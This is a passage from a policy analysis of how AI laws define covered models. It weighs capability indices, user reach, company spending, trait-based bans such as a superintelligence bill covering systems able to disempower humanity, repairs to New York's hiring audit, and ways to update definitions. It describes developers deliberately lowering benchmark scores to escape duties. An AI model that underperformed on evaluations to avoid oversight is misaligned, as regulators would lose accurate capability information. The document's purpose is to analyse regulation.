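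Epoch AI, which publishes its own index of AI capabilities, changed its method in November 2026. A research group can change its method whenever it finds a better one. A regulator that did so would also have to decide whether models keep the legal status they had under the old method, and a company might gain or lose duties without having changed its model.

The index is therefore less likely than a fixed compute figure to tie the law to outdated science, but only if somebody keeps revising it. Each revision also makes the law less predictable.

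It also gives developers a reason to score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect companies to resist doing so because customers read the same scores. They propose banning training on the test questions, even to lower a score, and using the regulator's result if the regulator gets better performance with the same method.

One of their cost-saving suggestions, to exempt models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro from the remaining tests, would make manipulation easier. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 68.4%, so lowering its score on that one test by 3.5 points would exempt it from the rest, even though its index of 1.34 was well above the threshold.

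An honest mistake can have the same effect. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from bottom because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the error and present the table only as a demonstration. In a real classification, a provider could deliberately get the same result by tightly limiting the length of answers.

### Counting users

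A capability index would still miss a mediocre model with a huge audience. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that such a model can do harm that a little-used one can't. If a chatbot gives slanted answers about politics or repeats stereotypes, the effect on one person may be trivial, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. They consider these harms less severe than a catastrophe but almost certain to be happening already.

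Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes somebody who types a question into a chatbot but not somebody who reads an article it wrote, because counting readers would include nearly every internet user. Companies would report how many users sent each model more than a set number of requests in a month. Röttger and colleagues reject public figures such as downloads because these don't show how many people use a model, and they reject surveys because few people know which version of a model they are using.

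Users are harder to count when other companies build products on a model. Suppose 600,000 people use a developer's own chatbot, and 2,000 customers connect their software to the model. One of those customers runs an app with 3 million users. From its own records, the developer would count 602,000 users, but the real number is about 3.6 million. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require the app's operator to report too, and the regulator would add up the figures for each model. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to matter little.

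Their scheme needs two thresholds. Companies would start reporting at a few thousand users, which might require reports from hundreds of companies. A model's reach would affect its classification only at a higher threshold, perhaps millions of users. Nobody has the data to set either number yet, so they suggest collecting reports for several months first.

User counts should remain useful over time, because they don't depend on how developers train or test models. It is also hard for a provider to keep its user count low without turning customers away. A provider might split its users among several versions of a model, but the Commission already treats later versions from the same provider as one model.

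The larger drawback is uncertainty, because a provider can't know in advance how popular a model will be. It could acquire duties months after release and lose them when its users move on. It would also be doing an assessment after release that the EU's Code of Practice expects before a model goes on the market.

The duties may also fail to address bias, the main reason for counting users. A provider whose model qualified through reach would have to assess the Code's four named risks but might decide not to evaluate bias. Röttger and colleagues think most of the duties are general enough to cover bias as well, but the Code would need to require it.

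### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the rules to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks counts toward that threshold.

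They compare AI developers with banks, which face different rules depending on their size. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Similarly, an AI company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. Rules about individual models would miss both. A company-based law also avoids arguments over when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company would report regularly on all its models.

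Most companies would know whether they were near $1 billion, so there should be few disputes about who is covered. Any disputes would be about accounting. For example, a company that buys $3 billion of chips would exceed the threshold if it counted the whole price at once, but might stay under it if it spread the cost over five years and recorded $600 million a year.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers could hide much of their work if the rules ignored repeated computation and abandoned experiments. A figure for all research spending avoids part of this problem because it includes failed experiments.

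A company could also divide its research among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious.

Spending is less sensitive than compute to changes in how developers improve their models. A spending threshold would have covered OpenAI even when it began to rely more on run-time computing. It would still need adjusting as budgets grow, though probably less often than a compute threshold.

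Its main weakness is that smaller companies can build dangerous models. If models well behind the leaders become able to help with a biological weapon, a law limited to the biggest spenders won't cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. The protein model ESM3 would fall outside their sample text however much its developer spent, because the developer didn't build it for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

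They also consider a hybrid that would regulate all of a company's risky activities once it trains a single model with more than 10^26 operations. This would cover more than the model itself, but it would bring back the disputes about counting compute.

### Naming the dangerous traits

Lawmakers can also describe the systems they are worried about directly, without using a proxy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

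The bill would ban both kinds and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it allows prison sentences of up to 20 years in some cases but has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI, partly because it also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. The summary's wording partly supports the objection, because it doesn't specify which humans a system must match. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 90 of 100 tasks and the best specialist on 10. A prosecutor could argue that it matches human performance across a broad range, and its developer could dispute that.

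The vagueness would matter less if the definition only triggered an investigation, but under a ban, a developer that misjudges an unfinished model risks prosecution. The second definition is no easier to apply, because nobody can safely run the test that would show whether a model meets it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise another problem with definitions of this kind. If a law applies once a model shows a dangerous trait, its developer has a reason not to look for one. That would be a serious loss, since the public currently learns about such traits largely from developers' research. Regulators could run the tests themselves if they had the staff and access.

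Trait lists go out of date more slowly than the other approaches. A description of people losing control of a system still applies after developers change how they train it. Even a vague definition may be better than an unwritten one, because companies can comply with its wording or contest it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's blueprint for federal law, claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria".

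### Repairs to the hiring audit

Gerchick and colleagues would keep the impact ratio in New York's law but change how auditors calculate and publish it. Auditors would report disparities across the whole range of scores, using measures that reflect the cut-offs employers actually use. To improve the ratio at those cut-offs, a vendor would have to change who gets an interview, so complying with the letter of the law would come closer to serving its purpose.

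The drawback is that employers could no longer rely so easily on a vendor's general audit. Suppose 55% of men and 50% of women score above 70, while 20% of men and 10% of women score above 85. An employer with a cut-off of 70 would report a ratio of 0.91 for women, and one with a cut-off of 85 would report 0.5. Both ratios would be correct for the same tool, and neither employer could know its ratio until it had chosen a cut-off.

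Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to publish ranges that allow for missing data. In the earlier example with 100 applicants of unknown race, the audit would report 0.71 to 1.10 instead of 0.9. This would be less convenient than a single number, because a rejected applicant's lawyer would quote the lower figure and the employer's lawyer the higher one, but a single number looks more certain than it is. Publishing ranges would also give employers a reason to persuade more applicants to answer the questions about race and sex, since more answers would narrow the range.

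A public register would reduce certainty the least. Employers would have to file a compliant audit with the city before using a tool. The city would publish all the audits in one place, in a machine-readable format, and keep the old ones. Anyone could then see which employers had failed to renew. The register wouldn't reveal employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt unless the city also required every employer claiming an exemption to file a statement explaining why.

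Another recommendation is to publish guidelines on how auditors reach an overall conclusion, as financial auditors must. This would stop each firm from inventing its own version of a "pass". But somebody would have to decide how low a ratio can be before the conclusion is unfavourable, and the city has so far avoided doing so.

### Making a definition easier to change

Lawmakers can combine any of these measures with provisions for correcting or replacing them.

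| Provision | What it helps with | Cost in certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Lawmakers must renew or replace an old measure | Companies don't know what will apply after that date |
| Scheduled review | Somebody must compare the measure with current evidence | Small, if the reviewers can leave it alone |
| Updating by an agency | The measure can change without a new law | A model's status may change while its developer is planning or training it |
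| Rebuttable presumption | Companies can contest a misleading result | The outcome depends on the regulator's judgement |

An expiry date might have helped with the four-fifths rule of 1978. The rule stayed in force unless several agencies agreed to change it. With an expiry date, they would also have had to agree to keep it. If they had failed to agree, employers would have lost a common formula with nothing to replace it. A law can reduce that risk by naming a fallback. If the EU's compute presumption expired, for example, the open-ended test of high-impact capabilities would still apply, though providers would find it harder to predict the result.

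A law works better if it both requires reviews of its threshold and gives an agency the power to update it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts the EU's power to amend its threshold with California's SB 53, which requires only an annual reassessment. The EU hasn't changed its figure, which shows that the power alone isn't enough, and a reassessment alone may produce only a report. A law could require the agency to change the number by a fixed date or publish its reasons for keeping it. To protect companies that had already made plans, the agency could apply a new number only to training runs that began several months later.

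The think tank wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation maintain a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* identifies two developments in US law relevant to such a plan. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, as they did under the Chevron doctrine. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. Congress would therefore be wise to specify what the agency may change and on what grounds, or companies could challenge each update in court.

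A rebuttable presumption corrects only the error of wrongly including a company, because companies have no reason to contest a measure that wrongly leaves them out. The EU deals with wrongful exclusion by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. New York City's audit law has neither mechanism. The city could presume that a ratio below 0.8 at the real cut-off calls for an investigation, unless the employer shows that one more successful applicant would have changed the result. The ratio would then have a consequence, but employers would have a stronger reason to argue that their tools fall outside the law.
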